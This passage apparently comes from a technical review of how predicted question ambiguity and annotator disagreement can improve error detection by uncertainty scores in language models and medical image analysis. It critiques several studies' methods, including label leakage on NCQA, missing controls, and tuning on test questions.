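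Splitting the AmbigQA results by question type helps show where the gain comes from. These are the ratios for Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy and the penalty design.

| Ambiguity information | All questions | Clear only | Ambiguous only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.538 | 0.296 |
| True label | 0.446 | 0.538 | 0.295 |
| Predicted label | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.371 |

A true label adds the same amount to the score of every ambiguous question, so it can't change their order, and the whole gain comes from ranking ambiguous questions against clear ones. Predicted labels also improve the order within each group. Clear questions should differ little in ambiguity, so at least part of that improvement probably comes from something other than ambiguity.

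Iterative prompting on TriviaQA is a stronger example. Its score is nearly useless for detecting Qwen3-14B's errors there, with an AUROC of 0.542. Adding predicted ambiguity raises the AUROC to 0.737, but adding the true ambiguity label raises it only to 0.588. Since the score contributes so little, most of the 0.737 must come from the ambiguity predictor, which is therefore better at detecting errors than at detecting ambiguity (AUROC 0.622). The true ambiguity label alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.55 for errors, because the model got 33% of the ambiguous questions wrong and 26% of the clear ones.

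The extra information may come from the language model's internal activations. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the ambiguity predictor inconsistently, in one passage as using only the uncertainty scores and in others as also using activations. On AmbigQA with Llama-3.1-8B, each uncertainty score alone detects ambiguity with an AUROC of about 0.54, the activations reach 0.71 to 0.73, and the finished predictor reaches 0.72, so it very likely uses activations. Because activations can also reveal errors directly, a fair comparison would give the baseline the same activations without any ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues do not report this comparison.

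The way they chose settings is another reason for caution about small gains. On AmbigQA and TriviaQA, they tried up to 15 combinations of network size and learning rate and reported the best result on the same questions they had used to choose it. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. The baseline had the same advantage, but a difference of 0.01 between two best results is weak evidence of an improvement.

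### When the label gives away the outcome

The largest gains are on NCQA, where the true label raises Qwen3-14B's ratio with all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct for ambiguous questions in NCQA, so the model can't get those questions wrong. Its accuracy figures imply that 82 of the 100 test questions were ambiguous and that all eight errors were on the other 18.

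Anyone with the labels could reject those 18 questions first, in random order, and get an AUROC of 0.946 without any uncertainty score. With true labels, the reported AUROCs are 0.95 to 0.98, so the uncertainty scores add very little. With predicted labels and only eight errors to find, the results are erratic. Semantic entropy's ratio rises from 0.086 to 0.533 with two networks but falls to −0.545 with the penalty.

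Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, have a related problem. Their system infers people's intentions from images or video with accompanying text. It estimates one probability that the inputs don't belong together and another that the model misreads matching inputs, then combines them:

total risk = input risk + (1 − input risk) × model risk.

An input risk of 30% and a model risk of 20% give a total of 44%. On social-media posts, the combination detected failures with an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.790 for the input risk alone and 0.588 for the model risk alone. But Gao and colleagues created the bad inputs by pairing half the images or videos with the wrong text, and they counted every such pair as a failure. The result shows that checking for mismatched inputs helps. It provides little evidence about valid ambiguity, where a good answer exists and adding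 the input risk could lead the system to reject correct answers.

### Asking which meaning was intended

A system can also resolve an ambiguity by asking about it. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give one model several clarified versions of a question, whereas the usual ensemble gives several models the same question. A language model writes the clarifications, such as "this country refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" The entropy formula for ensembles still applies, but the mutual information is now between the answer and the clarification, so it measures the ambiguity. The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy of the answer after clarification.

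Suppose a question has two clarifications and the model gives a different name for each with certainty. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it due to the ambiguity. If the model splits evenly between the same two names under both clarifications, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it is due to the ambiguity. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty not due to ambiguity is epistemic only if ambiguous wording is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. No clarification helps predict a fair coin toss, so the formula would count that 1 bit as epistemic even though it is aleatoric.

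On 200 AmbigQA questions, the mutual information detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.536 to 0.554 for other methods. With the annotators' own clarifications it reached 0.898, but those clarifications already reveal which questions are ambiguous. The method also detected wrong answers slightly better than semantic entropy on a set of arithmetic problems (0.897 against 0.882) and clearly better on general-knowledge questions (0.723 against 0.638). The error-detection tests used the total entropy over rephrased questions, so they do not show that removing the part due to ambiguity improves error detection.

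A user can know that a question is ambiguous without knowing which words to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides the uncertainty among the phrases that cause it. ShaQ uses language models to find the ambiguous phrases, write possible meanings for each, answer the question under every combination of meanings, and group answers with the same meaning. It then gives each phrase a *Shapley value*, which is the fall in entropy from clarifying that phrase, averaged over every order in which the phrases could be clarified.

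Here is an invented case with two phrases, A and B.

| Clarified | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| A only | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Clarifying A removes 1.6 bits if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1.0. For B the figures are 1.4 and 0.2, so its value is 0.8. The two values add up to the 1.8 bits that clarifying both phrases removes. Measuring each phrase only after clarifying the other would give 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 1.2 of the 1.8 bits uncounted.

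ShaQ detected ambiguous questions on AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.658. When Lee and colleagues ran Hou and colleagues' method, it reached 0.607, well below the original 0.717, so these figures depend a good deal on the set-up. On AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs with more complicated ambiguities, ShaQ did much better than Hou and colleagues' method (0.777 against 0.554).

Lee and colleagues also had a language model play the user and rewrite ambiguous AmbigQA questions using each method's output. Rewrites based on ShaQ lowered the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.039 and took 5.5 word changes, compared with 0.033 and 6.5 for semantic entropy. The published averages are consistent with a sample of only 33 questions, and the test did not check whether the new answers were correct, so the model could have become more certain of a wrong answer.

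Their clinical examples come from interviews in which medical professionals played both doctor and patient. ShaQ had access only to the conversation so far. When one patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", it flagged the phrase because it could mean pus or blood, and the doctor next asked about blood. In another interview, it flagged a remark about when someone first "was noted to have a fever", which might not be when the fever began. Lee and colleagues present a few such cases without counting false alarms or missed ambiguities, so the examples don't show how reliably the method finds ambiguities.

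Clarifying a question should make errors easier to detect, since the scores work better on clear questions, but neither group tested this directly. Clarification also requires someone who knows the intended meaning. For example, a patient can say whether there was blood, and an orthodontist can say which definition of the chin's tip the clinic uses, though knowing the definition won't be enough to locate the point on a blurred X-ray.

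### Medical images

No published study of medical images appears to have added an estimate of annotator disagreement to an error detector and measured the gain. *CheXthought* (2026) comes closest. Each of its chest X-rays has 2 to 36 independent readers, and its model predicts from the image how often the readers disagree with each other and how often three other AI models disagree with the readers. On 300 held-out images, the model predicted an average disagreement between readers of 36.0%, and the actual average was 31.8%. A model could come this close to the average without identifying which images the readers disagree on.

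*CheXthought* evaluates the two predictions separately, but they would be more useful for error detection together. If AI models disagree with readers far more often than readers disagree with each other, the models are probably wrong. If both rates are high, the image is probably ambiguous.

Other studies estimate ambiguity but don't test whether it helps detect errors. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) predicts from a photograph how well annotators' outlines will agree, but uses the prediction to improve diagnosis rather than to detect wrong diagnoses. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) finds that its model's entropy is highest at the pixels where experts disagree, and proposes using entropy to refer ambiguous regions. Referral would help only if the model's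 errors were in those regions.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests error detection on outlines of anatomical structures in CT and MRI scans. It used disagreement between networks trained on different parts of the data to detect poor outlines, with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but it did not use an estimate of annotator disagreement. *Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI* cites a recent study of head and neck tumours that describes the link between model uncertainty and inter-observer variability as unexplored.

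A first test could use the 100 cephalograms on which Thaler and colleagues collected eleven marks per landmark. A researcher could train one error detector on the heatmap score alone and a second on the score plus a prediction of the annotators' spread. A third detector, the control missing from the language-model experiment, would get the same extra inputs as the second but no disagreement labels. With error measured as distance from the annotators' average mark, comparing the three would show whether the predicted spread helps a detector discount high scores that come from disagreement.
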